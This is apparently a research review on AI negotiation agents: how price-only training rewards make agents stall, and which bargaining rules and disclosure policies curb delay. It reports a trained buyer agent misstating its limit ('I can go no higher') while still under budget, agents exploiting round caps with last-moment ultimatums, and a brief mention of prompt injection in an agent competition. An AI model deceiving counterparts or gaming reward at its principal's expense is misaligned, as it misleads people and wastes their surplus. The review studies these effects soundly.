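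The risk that talks will break down can make such an agent settle sooner. If the other side walks away with probability b after each refusal, waiting is worth (1 − b)(x + hg), so the risk has the same effect as a discount factor of 1 − b. In the $40 example, an agent with a price-only reward should accept if b is above 4.8%. But b depends on how readily the training opponents walk away, not on the principal's costs. An agent that trained against sellers who never walk away would learn to wait even if its principal's production line stood idle.

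### What earlier learning agents did

Researchers saw this effect before they trained language models to bargain. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small neural network by trial and error against a programmed opponent that conceded steadily over 20 rounds. Without discounting, later deals earned the network higher rewards. Its negotiations grew longer during training, until it ran into the deadline and received a penalty.

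Chang also worked out when the network should accept. If the opponent's offer in round t is proportional to t^(1/c), where a higher c means faster early concessions, the best time is

t = −1/(c ln δ)

or the deadline if that comes first. Against a steady opponent (c = 1), an agent with δ = 0.9 should accept after nine or ten rounds. With δ = 0.99 the formula gives about 99 rounds, so the agent should wait for the deadline. Discounting therefore shortens the wait, but even an agent that loses 10% a round has a reason to use up half the available time if its opponent reliably concedes.

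*Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Renting, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system that learned to negotiate over randomly generated problems with several issues. It had 40 rounds, earned nothing if it failed to agree, and lost nothing by agreeing late. Three of its four basic training opponents lowered their demands as time passed, so under the waiting condition it should accept late. However, the main results are average payoffs, which don't show whether the agent waited, because it could also raise its payoff by making better offers.

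There is similar evidence from real market data. According to Bergemann and colleagues, Green and Plunkett trained neural networks on eBay records in 2022, and the resulting agents outperformed people by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer.

### Training language models on profit

Three studies from 2026 trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 model to bargain over real product listings, and none included time in the reward. Shuze Daniel Liu, Claire Chen and colleagues trained a buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and a seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*. Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller models to play both roles.

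The table shows results on products the models had not seen, before and after training. "Share" is what the trained side won in completed deals. For the seller with three buyers, it is a share of the gap between cost and list price.

| Trained agent | Opponent in training | Limit | Deals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Untrained copy of itself | 6 turns | 73% → 92% | 24% → 84% |
| Seller | Three copies of the trained buyer | 7 messages in all, 3 per buyer | 36% → 83% | 5% → 70% |
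| Seller (Bergemann's larger model) | GPT-4.1 | 10 rounds | 97% → 99% | 39% → 40% |

The buyer's reward was the share of the surplus it won. It got 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget or broke the format. It played 512 negotiations between updates, and its behaviour went through four phases over 60 updates.

In the first 12 updates the buyer learned to open with much lower offers. From the 12th to the 20th it opened so low that sellers kept refusing or walked away. Deals became rarer than at any other time in training, and conversations peaked in length. The average reward levelled off because a few very cheap purchases made up for the failures. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little, and deals recovered. After the 30th update it began to open lower again and conversations grew longer, but this time it still made a deal in about 90% of negotiations.

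This is the clearest demonstration that a price-only reward can produce longer negotiations and, for a while, deadlock. It doesn't show how much of the extra length was stalling, because a buyer that opens lower also has to raise its offer further to reach a price the seller can accept.

One transcript shows the buyer misstating its limit. It had a budget of $56 for a cologne that was listed at $70 and cost the seller about $23. It opened at $10, moved to $25 and then to $30, and wrote, "I can go no higher. That's my best offer." The seller accepted $30. Before training, the same model had opened at $50 and agreed to pay its full $56 on the second turn.

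The buyer's toughness did more harm against a stronger seller. The buyer made a deal in 75% of negotiations with GPT-5.4, which it had not met in training, while an untrained GPT-5.4 buyer made one in 91%. The trained buyer still earned more on average, but the extra failures reduced the combined gain, so the seller must have lost more than the buyer gained.

### Why the seller had no deadlock phase

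The seller with three buyers earned a reward equal to its share of the gap between cost and list price, 0 for no sale, and −1 for selling below cost or breaking the rules. It spent its first 12 updates learning not to sell at a loss. From then until the 30th update, it mainly learned to close more deals, still at prices near its cost. It then began to hold out for higher prices, and its share rose from about 15% to 68% by the 72nd update. The researchers report no period of deadlock, but negotiation length was not among the five measures they tracked.

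The seller had seven messages to divide among three buyers who could each take three, so each message to one buyer left fewer for the others. This put the seller at a disadvantage if it delayed, even though the reward did not depend explicitly on time. The seller also started out making few deals, so it could gain more by learning to close them than by demanding higher prices. Either difference could explain why it avoided deadlock, but the study did not vary them separately.

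The trained seller also used some of the delay to find a buyer who would pay more. In one example, a product cost the seller $18.75, and a buyer bid $10.45, then $18, then $32.50, which the seller accepted. The first two bids were below cost, so refusing them was not stalling. The untrained seller had sold the same product for $19 without contacting the other two buyers. In the standard test, the trained seller made 99.5% of its sales to the buyer with the largest budget.

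Even so, about 17% of its games in that test ended without a sale, although one buyer could always afford the list price. When the researchers changed the market to five buyers and nine messages, the trained seller made a sale in 71% of games and GPT-5.1 in 95%. The trained seller won a larger share when it did sell (77% against 42%), so its average reward was higher and its principal was better off despite the lost sales.

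### When training made agents settle more

Bergemann and colleagues got nearly the opposite result from reinforcement learning. They first trained their models to imitate negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. This raised the models' share of the surplus by 15 to 40 percentage points in every combination of model, role and opponent, but lowered deal rates in most of them. The larger model's deal rate as a seller against GPT-4.1 fell from 97% to 49%. To make up for the lost sales, it would have needed about 78% of the surplus in each deal, but its average never exceeded 68% in any price range.

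Reinforcement learning then raised the deal rate to 99%, and the share fell back almost to where it had started. The smaller model even sold at a loss more often than it had before any training. When no deal could benefit both sides, it did so in 6.5% of negotiations with o3-mini, up from 4%.

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, since closing a deal could earn reward for surplus and walking away never could. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the buyer in the first study also earned 0 for walking away and still became very tough. The opponents may explain some of the difference. Under the waiting condition, holding out is more profitable against an opponent that gives way, and the untrained Qwen seller eventually gave the trained buyer 84% of the surplus.

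Two other features of Bergemann's training may have discouraged long talks. The reward included up to 1.5 points for valid and consistent moves, and an agent that rejected an offer and later accepted a worse one lost a quarter of a point. This penalty equaled the reward for a quarter of the surplus, so a failed attempt to stall could substantially reduce an agent's reward. Very long negotiations could also exceed the amount of text the system could process. Those that did received a reward of zero and had almost no direct effect on learning, so the models had little chance to learn whether such long talks improved their results.

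### The pull of agreeableness

Most chatbots also learn from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes the highly rated kind more common. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* attributes models' needless concessions to this training.

This kind of training adds a refusal penalty to the waiting condition. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for price but acts as if each refusal carried a $3 penalty. It will accept the $40 deal, because waiting improves the price by only $2 on average. Agreeableness can therefore cancel out the effect of leaving time out of the reward, but only by luck, because the penalty doesn't depend on how much the delay costs the principal.

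Some of the results fit this explanation. Against the seller used in training, an untrained GPT-5.4 buyer gave up a lot of money without getting more agreements than the trained buyer. It made a deal 92% of the time, about as often as the trained buyer, but won only 44% of the surplus in those deals.

Other results fit this explanation less well. An agreeable seller should make plenty of sales, but the untrained Qwen seller made a sale in only 36% of its games and broke its own cost limit in 15%, which looks more like incompetence than politeness. The buyer study also attributes weak bargaining to "artificial empathy", but GPT-5.4's share barely changed when the seller begged, from 44% to 42%. The trained buyer's share fell more, from 84% to 70%. GPT-5.4's share fell much further, to 14%, against a seller told to be insulting, though that seller may also have asked for higher prices.

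These comparisons are between a model trained on profit and models that differ from it in many other ways. A direct test would compare how one model bargains before and after training on human feedback. Bergemann's results suggest that human feedback is not the only possible cause, since training on negotiation outcomes also made the models settle more readily.

### When both sides learn

In the three studies, the agent trained against fixed opponents. If both sides learn, each changes how much the other can gain by waiting, and one side may end up making most of the concessions.

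*Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) describes simulated apple and banana farmers that learned to trade. The two roles had equal opportunities, and at first each farmer earned about 1,000 points a game by making offers that the system matched. The researchers then added an action that accepted the best offer nearby. Apple farmers soon stopped making offers and only accepted them. Banana farmers set the terms, sometimes asking for two apples for one banana, and earned almost 1,500 points. Apple farmers were no poorer, still earning just over 1,000, but nearly all the gain from the extra trade went to the banana farmers. Other agents have little reason to improve their offers to an agent that has learned to accept the best one available.

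In another variant, the farmers could trade only by giving each other fruit, and they stopped giving almost immediately. The recipient could keep the fruit and give nothing back, so whoever gave first faced the same problem as a supplier who invests before agreeing on a price.

In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) had two copies of Google's Gemma 3 play a war of attrition for a prize worth 5. Each player lost 2 for the first step of waiting, and the loss halved with each later step. After five steps, a player had lost 3.875 and could lose only another 0.125 however long it continued. It therefore made sense either to give in at the start or to keep going.

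Before fine-tuning, a notable share of games ended with both players surrendering, so both paid and neither won. Some of these were stalemates, because the game forced both to surrender at step 30. After fine-tuning, this never happened, and more games ended with just one player surrendering. But the researchers trained the models towards the game's equilibrium, using correct answers and another model's evaluations as well as preferences between outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to settle who yields, but not that they would learn this from profit alone.

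For agents that do learn from profit, evolutionary theory predicts that the rate of conceding will move towards a wasteful equilibrium, provided that strategies with higher payoffs spread. In Maynard Smith's game with a $100 prize and a cost of $1 a minute, that equilibrium is 1% a minute. If the population concedes at 2% a minute, waiting one more minute costs $1 and brings in $2 on average, so more patient strategies spread. At 0.5%, the extra minute brings in only 50 cents, so strategies that quit earlier spread.

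This changes if agents can tell buyers from sellers and learn a different strategy for each role. Suppose buyers happen to concede slightly faster than 1% a minute. Sellers then gain by waiting longer, which gives buyers a reason to concede even sooner. The difference grows until buyers always give in immediately, which is one of the conventions that avoid the contest. Chance would have decided which side got the worse terms. The apple farmers' position looks similar, although their game was not a war of attrition.

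If the reward omits losses from waiting, the equilibrium concession rate falls to zero. Holding out is then worthwhile if there is any chance the other side will concede, so neither agent has a reason to yield before the deadline. These population-level predictions come from the theory, and neither experiment tested them.

### Putting time into the reward

A developer can correct a price-only reward by multiplying the principal's gain by its real discount factor, δ, once for each round of delay. In the ten-round example, the $58 deal would then score about $22, and the agent would do better to take $40 at the start. The developer can get the same expected reward by ending each training negotiation with probability 1 − δ after every round and giving zero reward when that happens. A fixed turn limit doesn't have the same effect, because waiting doesn't reduce the reward until the last turn.

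The discount should depend on elapsed time rather than the number of messages, since most of a principal's losses come from slow steps such as a manager's approval.

The claim that counting time in the reward would shorten negotiations rests so far only on a derivation, since none of the three language-model studies compared a reward that counted time with one that did not. The closest evidence comes from changing the prompt. In Liang and Xu's experiment, agents took longer to agree when the instructions left out the discount factors.

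Even a correct discount factor accounts only for the losses of the agent's own principal. With δ = 0.9 and a gain of $10 available now, the agent needs an average improvement of only $1.11 to justify delaying a round, so it will still stall for an average improvement of $2. Better rewards can stop an agent from stalling when delay hurts its own principal, but not when it hurts only the other side.

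## Which bargaining rules discourage delay?

When better rewards cannot stop an agent from stalling, a marketplace, or two firms that often deal with each other, can change the bargaining protocol. For example, a fee for each round makes stalling expensive for the agent that does it. But when neither side knows the other's value, changing the protocol usually cannot recover the whole surplus.

### The limit on any rule

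In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied sales between one buyer and one seller who each know only their own value for the item. The two ranges of possible values overlap, so neither side can be sure that a deal is worthwhile. The paper proves that no set of rules can then ensure that the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more, unless one side expects to lose by taking part or an outsider puts in money.

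Each side can usually get a better price by lying. Sellers exaggerate their costs and buyers understate their values, so some worthwhile deals fall through. In the $60/$100 sale, a marketplace could prevent either side from improving its price by lying if it charged the buyer the seller's reported cost, $60, and paid the seller the buyer's reported value, $100. But the marketplace would have to cover the $40 difference.

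Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. If every worthwhile sale went ahead, the average gain would be $16.67, counting pairs with nothing to gain as zero. To make all those sales happen, the outsider would have to pay an average subsidy of at least $16.67, which is as much as the two sides would gain.

Without a subsidy, the best possible rules allow a sale only if the buyer's value is at least $25 above the seller's cost. Let d be the difference as a fraction of $100. Positive differences have a probability density of 1 − d, so the average gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1:

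(1/2 − 1/3) − (1/32 − 1/192) = 9/64

This is $14.06, or about 84% of the possible gain. The rules miss 44% of worthwhile sales, but only those with small gains.

The same limit applies to delay. If waiting a round reduces the value of a deal by 10% for both sides, a certain deal in the next round is worth the same as a 90% chance of a deal now. A protocol can replace slow deals with missed ones, but in this example the combined loss from delay and missed deals is always at least 16%.

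The theorem does not apply in some cases. If the seller's cost is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's value is either $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile sale. The theorem also assumes that each side lies whenever it would benefit from doing so. Two agents that always told the truth could realise the whole surplus, but either principal would gain by switching to an agent that lied.

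### Deadlines and round caps

A deadline limits how long talks can last but gives neither side much reason to finish early. If there is no penalty for waiting until five o'clock, an agent can refuse a fair offer at noon and still accept a similar one at 4:59. Sehgal and colleagues report that, in studies of people, concessions increase and agreements cluster near deadlines. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker studied this effect experimentally in 1988. Last-minute deals can also fall through. If one final message in ten arrives too late, the parties lose an average of $4 from a $40 surplus.

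Language models may miss a deadline even when they are not delaying strategically. In the job negotiations described earlier, a countdown raised GPT-4.1's deal rate from 45% to 72%. For GPT-5.1-chat-latest, adding a reminder to "act with urgency" to every message worked even better than a countdown. A marketplace that sets a time limit should therefore keep reminding agents of it, or limit the number of turns instead.

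A cap on the number of rounds also affects who gets more, because the last proposer can make an ultimatum. Suppose both sides know each other's values and have a discount factor of 0.9. With one round left, the proposer keeps the whole surplus. With n rounds left, it keeps

xₙ = 1 − 0.9xₙ₋₁, where x₁ = 1

| Rounds allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 11 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposer's share | 100% | 10% | 91% | 34% | 69% | 53% |

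The two sides agree immediately in every case, so the cap on rounds changes only the split. Allowing eleven rounds instead of ten doubles the first proposer's share, so a firm that writes the protocol could choose the number that favours its own agent.

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested short message limits on ten models, each bargaining over a price with a copy of itself. Each negotiation allowed two, four or six messages. The agent sending the last message could only accept or reject, so the side that started also made the last offer. When both agents knew what the item was worth to each side and the limit was two messages, GPT-5.1 sellers won 97% of the gain from trade if they started and 0.4% if they did not. With six messages, those shares were 75% and 33%.

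GPT-5.1 also appears to have used the cap to its advantage. In the six-message games where both agents knew both values, it made the last possible offer in 57% of negotiations. The other side could then only accept or lose the deal, and in about three-quarters of these cases GPT-5.1 demanded a larger share than in its previous offer.

*GLEE* comes closest to testing longer caps directly. In one set of games, two agents bargained over a price with no penalty for delay. Shapira and colleagues allowed one round, ten rounds, or a large number that the agents did not know. When values were private, agents with ten rounds reached the right outcome (a sale if both could gain, otherwise none) about 4 percentage points more often than those with no known limit, and 9 to 10 points more often than those with one round. When both sides knew both values, agents did about equally well with ten rounds and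 with no known limit. But in games where agents divided a sum that shrank with time, a known limit of 12 rounds lowered efficiency. A moderate cap may therefore help agents close a sale without making them faster.

Keeping the round limit secret might prevent a last-minute rush, but agents that negotiate repeatedly can discover it. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes a bargaining agent whose developers noticed that supposedly unlimited games ended around round 99 or 100. They programmed it to match its opponent's last stated position near the end and to accept any gain at its last chance. This protects it from ending with nothing, but an opponent that knew the rule could wait and offer it almost nothing.

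A deadline also has to be final. If both principals still want a deal when time runs out, they will be tempted to extend the talks, and agents that expect an extension have no reason to hurry. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes a protocol that fixes the last turn at the start and forbids changing it. Two small Llama models reached agreement in all their negotiations under this protocol, compared with 93% to 97% in free conversation. The protocol also required offers in a fixed format, so the deadline may not explain the improvement. Another rule could even encourage stalling, because it required an agent to give a reason before making two concessions in a row.

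### When a known end date destroys cooperation

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested the effect of a known end date in a conflict game. In each period, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. Each agent did best by attacking alone and worst by being attacked while doing nothing. Both did better if neither attacked than if both did.

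Every game could last at most ten periods, but only some agents knew this. When the agents did not know the limit, 65% of 80 games ended in war. When they knew it, all 80 games ended in war, with 60 of the wars beginning in the first period and only one in the last. Anthropic's Sonnet kept the peace in every game when it did not know the limit, but never when it did.

Backward induction explains why the attacks came so early. In the tenth period there is no future cooperation to protect, so both agents should attack. Restraint in the ninth period then brings no reward either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Some of the agents wrote out this argument before attacking.

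Backward induction leads to immediate agreement when two parties haggle over a price, so this result does not show that deadlines make bargainers hold out. It is more relevant to informal promises. For example, a buyer that pays a supplier fairly to protect future orders has less reason to do so if both know which order will be the last. Two firms may therefore do better to set a deadline for each negotiation but no end date for their relationship.

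### Ending talks at random

A marketplace could instead end the talks with a probability of, say, 5% after every refusal. An agent that otherwise ignored delay would then act as if its discount factor were 0.95. That is just enough to make it accept the $40 deal in the earlier example instead of waiting for an average improvement of $2.

But random termination destroys some good deals. If agents still took three rounds to agree, roughly as long as in Liang and Xu's experiment, the rule would end about 10% of negotiations after the first or second refusal, before a deal. The rule is worthwhile only if it makes agents settle sooner.

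Whether a chance of termination does more good than harm depends on whether agents were underestimating the losses from delay. In the earlier contest, two possibly stubborn agents acted on a discount factor of 0.99 when the real one was 0.9, and lost about 72% of the surplus. A 5% chance of termination makes both agents concede about six times as fast, so the average contest lasts three or four rounds instead of about 25. About 17% of contests then end without a deal, but the total loss still falls to about 39% of the surplus.

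If the agents had already acted on the real discount factor of 0.9, the rule would not have helped. They would still have conceded sooner, but the losses from broken deals would have offset the gains from saving time, leaving the overall loss at about 20%.

The threat of termination must also be credible. Principals whose talks end by chance still want the deal and may start again elsewhere. Even if they can't, a side with a good alternative loses less from termination, so it can risk refusing offers more often.

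### Charging for each round

In the symmetric war of attrition, a higher cost of waiting shortens the contest, but the two sides together still spend an average of V, the value of the prize. If waiting costs each side c per minute and a marketplace charges each side an additional fee of f per minute, the average contest lasts V/(2(c + f)) minutes.

However, the fee is a payment, and whoever receives it can spend it on something else. The resources actually wasted are only

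V × c/(c + f)

If agents compete for a $100 prize and delay costs each of them $1 a minute, charging each a further $9 a minute cuts the average contest from 50 minutes to five. The delay then wastes $10, and the marketplace collects $90 in fees. If each agent instead had to do $9 worth of pointless computation every minute, the whole $100 would be wasted.

Who receives the fee also matters. A marketplace that keeps the fee profits from long contests. If it instead splits the money equally between the two bargainers, each gets back what it paid, and the fee no longer discourages waiting. If the agent that refuses an offer must pay the other side, the other side can make unacceptable offers just to collect the fee. It would be better to spend the money on something unrelated to the negotiation, such as lower charges for every user.

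A fee helps the bargainers themselves mainly when their agents ignore most of the real cost of delay. In an earlier example, waiting cost each principal $1 a minute, but the agents counted only $0.01, so each principal lost about $5,000 on average. If a fee of 99 cents a minute made the agents act on the full $1, each principal would lose about $50 to delay and pay another $50 in fees. The fee has to depend on time, because an agent charged by the message can stall without paying by staying silent.

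A flat fee favours the side that can more easily afford it. Suppose a shopper and a large retailer are $20 apart, each round costs each of them $2, and both know that the shopper can spend only $20 on fees. In the last round the shopper can afford, the retailer will pay another $2 to win $20, so the shopper would lose money by paying to continue. By backward induction, the shopper should give in at the start. This avoids delay, but only because the retailer can spend more on fees, and the retailer gets the whole $20. Charging a percentage of the price would reduce the fee on small deals, but both sides would still pay the same amount.

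### A single sealed bid

A seller and a buyer can avoid haggling by each submitting one secret price. Under a rule that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed in 1983, the sale goes ahead if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, and the buyer pays the average of the two.

Both sides still have a reason to shade their bids. If costs and values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, there is an equilibrium in which a seller with cost c and a buyer with value v name these prices:

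seller: (2/3)c + $25

buyer: (2/3)v + $8.33

In the $60/$100 sale, the seller asks for $65, the buyer offers $75, and they trade at $70. If the part were worth only $80 to the buyer, it would offer $61.67 and there would be no sale, although both could have gained. They trade only when v is at least $25 above c. Myerson and Satterthwaite's best possible rules have the same cutoff, so one sealed bid from each side achieves the 84% limit without delay.

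Sealed bids can also work much worse, with no trade at all. If the seller expects the buyer to offer nothing, it may as well ask for $100, and if the buyer expects that, it may as well offer nothing. The rule also depends on both sides accepting a failed bid as final. If they can haggle afterwards, each has a reason to shade its bid further and save its real offer for later.

Erdogan and colleagues tested one-shot auctions among AI agents, with three buyers and three sellers in each market. When agents knew only how the others' values and costs ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 agents realised 94.6% of the possible gains and GPT-5.1 agents realised 98.9%. The 84% limit for a sale between two parties does not apply to these larger markets. Revealing everyone's exact values made agents bid more aggressively, and the share realised by Opus agents fell to 64.1%.

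A rule that rewards honesty does not ensure that agents are honest. In Albayaydh and Zhao's auction, the highest of three bidders won the item and paid the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value was the best strategy. The winning bidder bid its exact value in all 30 trials with one Llama model but only once with the other, although the bidder who valued the item most still won every time.

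### A posted price

A posted price is even simpler, since each side can only say yes or no. If an outsider sets the price at $50 in the same example, a sale happens when the seller's cost is below $50 and the buyer's value is above it. One pair in four meets both conditions, and those pairs gain $50 on average. The average over all pairs is therefore $12.50, or 75% of the possible gain. Neither side can gain by lying or waiting.

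If the seller sets the price, it asks for halfway between its cost and $100. The two sides again realise 75% of the possible gain, but the seller now gets two-thirds of the realised gain. More generally, *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that trading at a fixed price can preserve at least half of the possible gains if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value.

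A posted price can prevent stalling only if the seller cannot lower it. Otherwise buyers will wait for a cut, as Coase argued. In the *GLEE* games with private values, AI agents with only one round missed more good outcomes than those with ten, which suggests that limiting agents to a single offer hurts them.

### Mediators

A mediator can collect both sides' values in confidence and propose a deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that this can reproduce the result of any bargaining game. The mediator asks each side for its value, works out what that side would have done in the game, and carries out the result. In the $0 to $100 example, it would call off any sale with a gain of less than $25, and otherwise set a price of

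(c + v)/3 + $16.67

For the $60/$100 sale, the price is again $70. Both sides can report honestly without losing out because the mediator has already made the adjustments they would have made themselves. But the mediator must also refuse to arrange a sale when the seller's cost is $60 and the buyer's value is $80. If it arranged that sale, both sides would learn to misreport their values.

Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator in a game where two agents traded several resources. With full information about both sides, the mediator found nearly the best possible trades. In practice, a mediator would have to rely on what the agents told it, and they might lie.

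A mediator can also help after the parties have agreed. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain, and 319 of the 344 participants reached agreement. In half of the experimental conditions, a language model then interviewed each side separately and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted. People who had this help rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale.

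This arrangement might also reduce delay between AI agents. Agents that know they can improve a deal later can settle now and still look for better terms. But an agent might also hold back an easy concession in the first talks so it has something to trade in the revision. Yang and Nyarko studied people, so their experiment does not show how agents would respond.

### Arbitration and escalation

An arbitrator can impose a deal when the parties fail to agree. Critics say this discourages concessions, an objection known as the "chilling effect". If the arbitrator splits the difference between the sides' last positions, a seller that lowers its demand by $10 before arbitration expects to get $5 less. Each side therefore does better by holding an extreme position and waiting for the arbitrator.

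Final-offer arbitration is meant to prevent this. Each side submits one offer, and the arbitrator must choose one of them without changing it, so an extreme offer is likely to lose. Suppose the arbitrator picks the offer closer to what it considers a fair price, and the two sides think this could equally be anything from $70 to $90. If the seller raises its offer by $1, it gains $1 in the half of cases where it wins, but its chance of winning falls by 2.5 percentage points. These effects balance when

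0.5 = 0.025 × (seller's offer − buyer's offer)

The final offers are therefore $20 apart, at $90 and $70. If the fair price could only be between $78 and $82, the offers would be $82 and $78. Final-offer arbitration brings the two sides close together only if they can predict what the arbitrator will consider fair.

People who dislike risk may settle to avoid the gamble of arbitration. An agent told to maximise expected profit has less reason to settle, because the average price is $80 either way. If arbitration costs each side $2, both gain slightly by agreeing on a price between $78 and $82. A language model could be a more predictable arbitrator, since both sides could test the same model in advance. But it might be vulnerable to the prompt injection that some agents used in the MIT competition.

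Escalation, which means passing stalled talks to a person, can be exploited in a similar way. If a manager usually offers more than the agent does, the other side will stall to reach the manager. Waiting for a person's approval also adds delay.

### How the rules compare

Liang and Xu recommend round caps, escalation rules for stalled talks and final-offer procedures for urgent contracts, but did not test any of them. Their own ten-round limit hardly mattered, since only 24 of the 2,160 main negotiations reached it without a deal. No published experiments appear to have tested random termination, per-round fees or final-offer arbitration between language-model agents.

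| Rule | Expected effect | Main cost or loophole | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | Limits the longest delay | Last-minute deals; the parties may extend it | Agents often miss time limits unless reminded (Sehgal and colleagues) |
| Round cap | Limits the number of offers | Favours the last proposer | Ten rounds beat one round or no known limit when values were private (Shapira and colleagues) |
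| Random termination | Makes every refusal risky | Destroys some good deals; the parties may restart talks | None found |
| Per-round fee | Shortens contests | Favours the richer side; wasteful unless someone receives the money | None found |
| Single sealed bid | Removes haggling | Shaded bids prevent some sales | High efficiency in small markets, but lower when agents knew exact values (Erdogan and colleagues) |
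| Posted price | Removes haggling | Misses more sales; fails if buyers expect a cut | One-round games did worst when values were private (Shapira and colleagues) |
| Mediator | Can replace haggling or improve a finished deal | Agents may lie to it | Nearly the best trades with full information (Erdogan and colleagues) |
| Final-offer arbitration | Punishes extreme offers | Offers stay far apart if the arbitrator is unpredictable | None found |
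| Escalation to a person | Breaks a deadlock | Slow; agents may stall to reach a softer negotiator | Recommended but untested (Liang and Xu) |

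## Do disclosure, verification and reputation shorten bargaining?

When bargainers delay because one side does not know what the deal is worth to the other, disclosure should in theory end the delay. But a bargainer that reveals its reservation value may lose far more than it would have lost from the delay.

In the earlier example, a seller with no costs does not know whether the buyer's value is $100 (with probability 80%) or $50, so it cuts its price once a day. The seller earns $53.70 on average, and the buyer gains $32.40. The deal is worth $90 on average, so delay wastes the remaining $3.90. If the seller knew the value, it would ask for practically all of it on the first day, and the buyer would accept. Disclosure would therefore save the $3.90, but the buyer would lose practically all of its $32.40 gain.

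The buyer loses much less if it can make offers too. Under Rubinstein's rules, a buyer known to value the good at $100 pays $52.63 when the seller makes the first offer, and one known to value it at $50 pays $26.32. But if buyers can prove their values, a $50 buyer will do so to get the lower price, and the seller will conclude that a buyer who offers no proof values the good at $100. Through this process, which economists call unravelling, a marketplace that makes proof optional may still reveal every buyer's value.

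It could instead reveal less, for example only that some price would benefit both sides. The agents would then avoid wasting time on a hopeless negotiation without learning how far they can push each other.

### How ten models used the information

Erdogan and colleagues compared this kind of partial disclosure with full disclosure and with none in price negotiations. Under partial disclosure, they told both agents that a mutually profitable price existed. Under full disclosure, they gave both agents the exact value and cost. Each model played itself 30 times for each level of disclosure and message limit.

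The closest evidence on length is GPT-5.1's tendency, described earlier, to make an offer at the last possible moment. In games with six messages, it did so in 57% of negotiations under full disclosure but only 17% under partial disclosure. Against three other models, the figures were 78% and 54%. More information was therefore associated with longer talks. Waiting carried no penalty in these games, and an agent informed of the other side's limit has a good reason to save its toughest demand for last.

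Full disclosure also led some models to agree more often but on lopsided terms. With four messages, GPT-5.1's agreement rate rose from 70% to 93%, but the average balance score of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. A score of 1 is an even split, and 0.24 corresponds to a split of about 94 to 6. But with six messages, full disclosure improved a combined score for agreement and balance in seven of the ten models. Very short talks were the least balanced, because with two messages the opening offer is an ultimatum. Under full disclosure, GPT-6 Sol's balance score was 0.06 with two messages and 0.83 with six.

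The effect of full disclosure also depended on the size of the surplus. When different models bargained with each other over a small surplus, disclosure improved the combined score for every pairing. Over a large surplus, it lowered the combined score for all three pairings that included GPT-5.1. Exact values probably help agents find a workable price when the surplus is small, but mostly help them claim more when almost any price would work.

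The same tension appeared when two agents traded stocks of goods. Partial disclosure meant knowing which goods the other side preferred, and full disclosure meant also knowing by how much. Moving from partial to full disclosure raised Claude Sonnet 5's combined gains from 72.1% to 85.6% of the maximum, but lowered those of GPT-6 Sol, which could already find nearly the best trades, from 97.7% to 90.8%. In markets where the second agent had the most scope to exploit the first, full disclosure more than doubled how often GPT-6 Sol made counteroffers that increased its own gain while shrinking the total. The second agent gained 11.1 percentage points and the first lost 22.5. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, good trades were harder to find, and full disclosure raised the combined gains for nine of the ten models.

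The trading games also provide the best evidence that disclosure can replace conversation. Allowing twelve messages instead of two raised GPT-5.1's combined gains by 30.6 points when the agents knew only their own values, but by only 2.8 points under full disclosure. The comparison covered just six markets, and the agents had something to discover by talking, unlike agents haggling over a single price.

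Full disclosure did the most damage in the one-shot auctions, where it lowered total gains for nine of the ten models. Besides the fall for Claude Opus 5.5 described earlier, Grok 4.7's gains fell from 97.4% of the maximum to 62.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 97% to 78%. The bids still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, who could have produced over 99% of the possible gains, but their prices did not meet. Suppose a buyer values an item at $90 and the seller's cost is $40. Once both know this, the seller may ask for $75 and the buyer offer $55, so a sale that would have produced a $50 gain fails. The auctions had no second round to correct this. In ordinary haggling, the same demands would probably lead to refusals and more rounds.

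### Can an agent believe "this is my final offer"?

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) directly measured how many rounds a buyer and a seller took to reach a deal. In each round, both named a price and sent a message, and they traded at the midpoint once the prices met or crossed. They had six rounds to agree, and an early deal earned no more than a late one. The table shows the average number of rounds to a deal.

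| Model | Both know both values | Neither knows the other's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.75 | 4.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.61 | 4.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.77 | 3.95 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.64 | 4.59 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.84 | 2.29 |

Across the five models, full information shortened the talks from 4.00 rounds to 3.92. The agents could have agreed on the midpoint in the first round, but they kept bargaining even though neither had private information.

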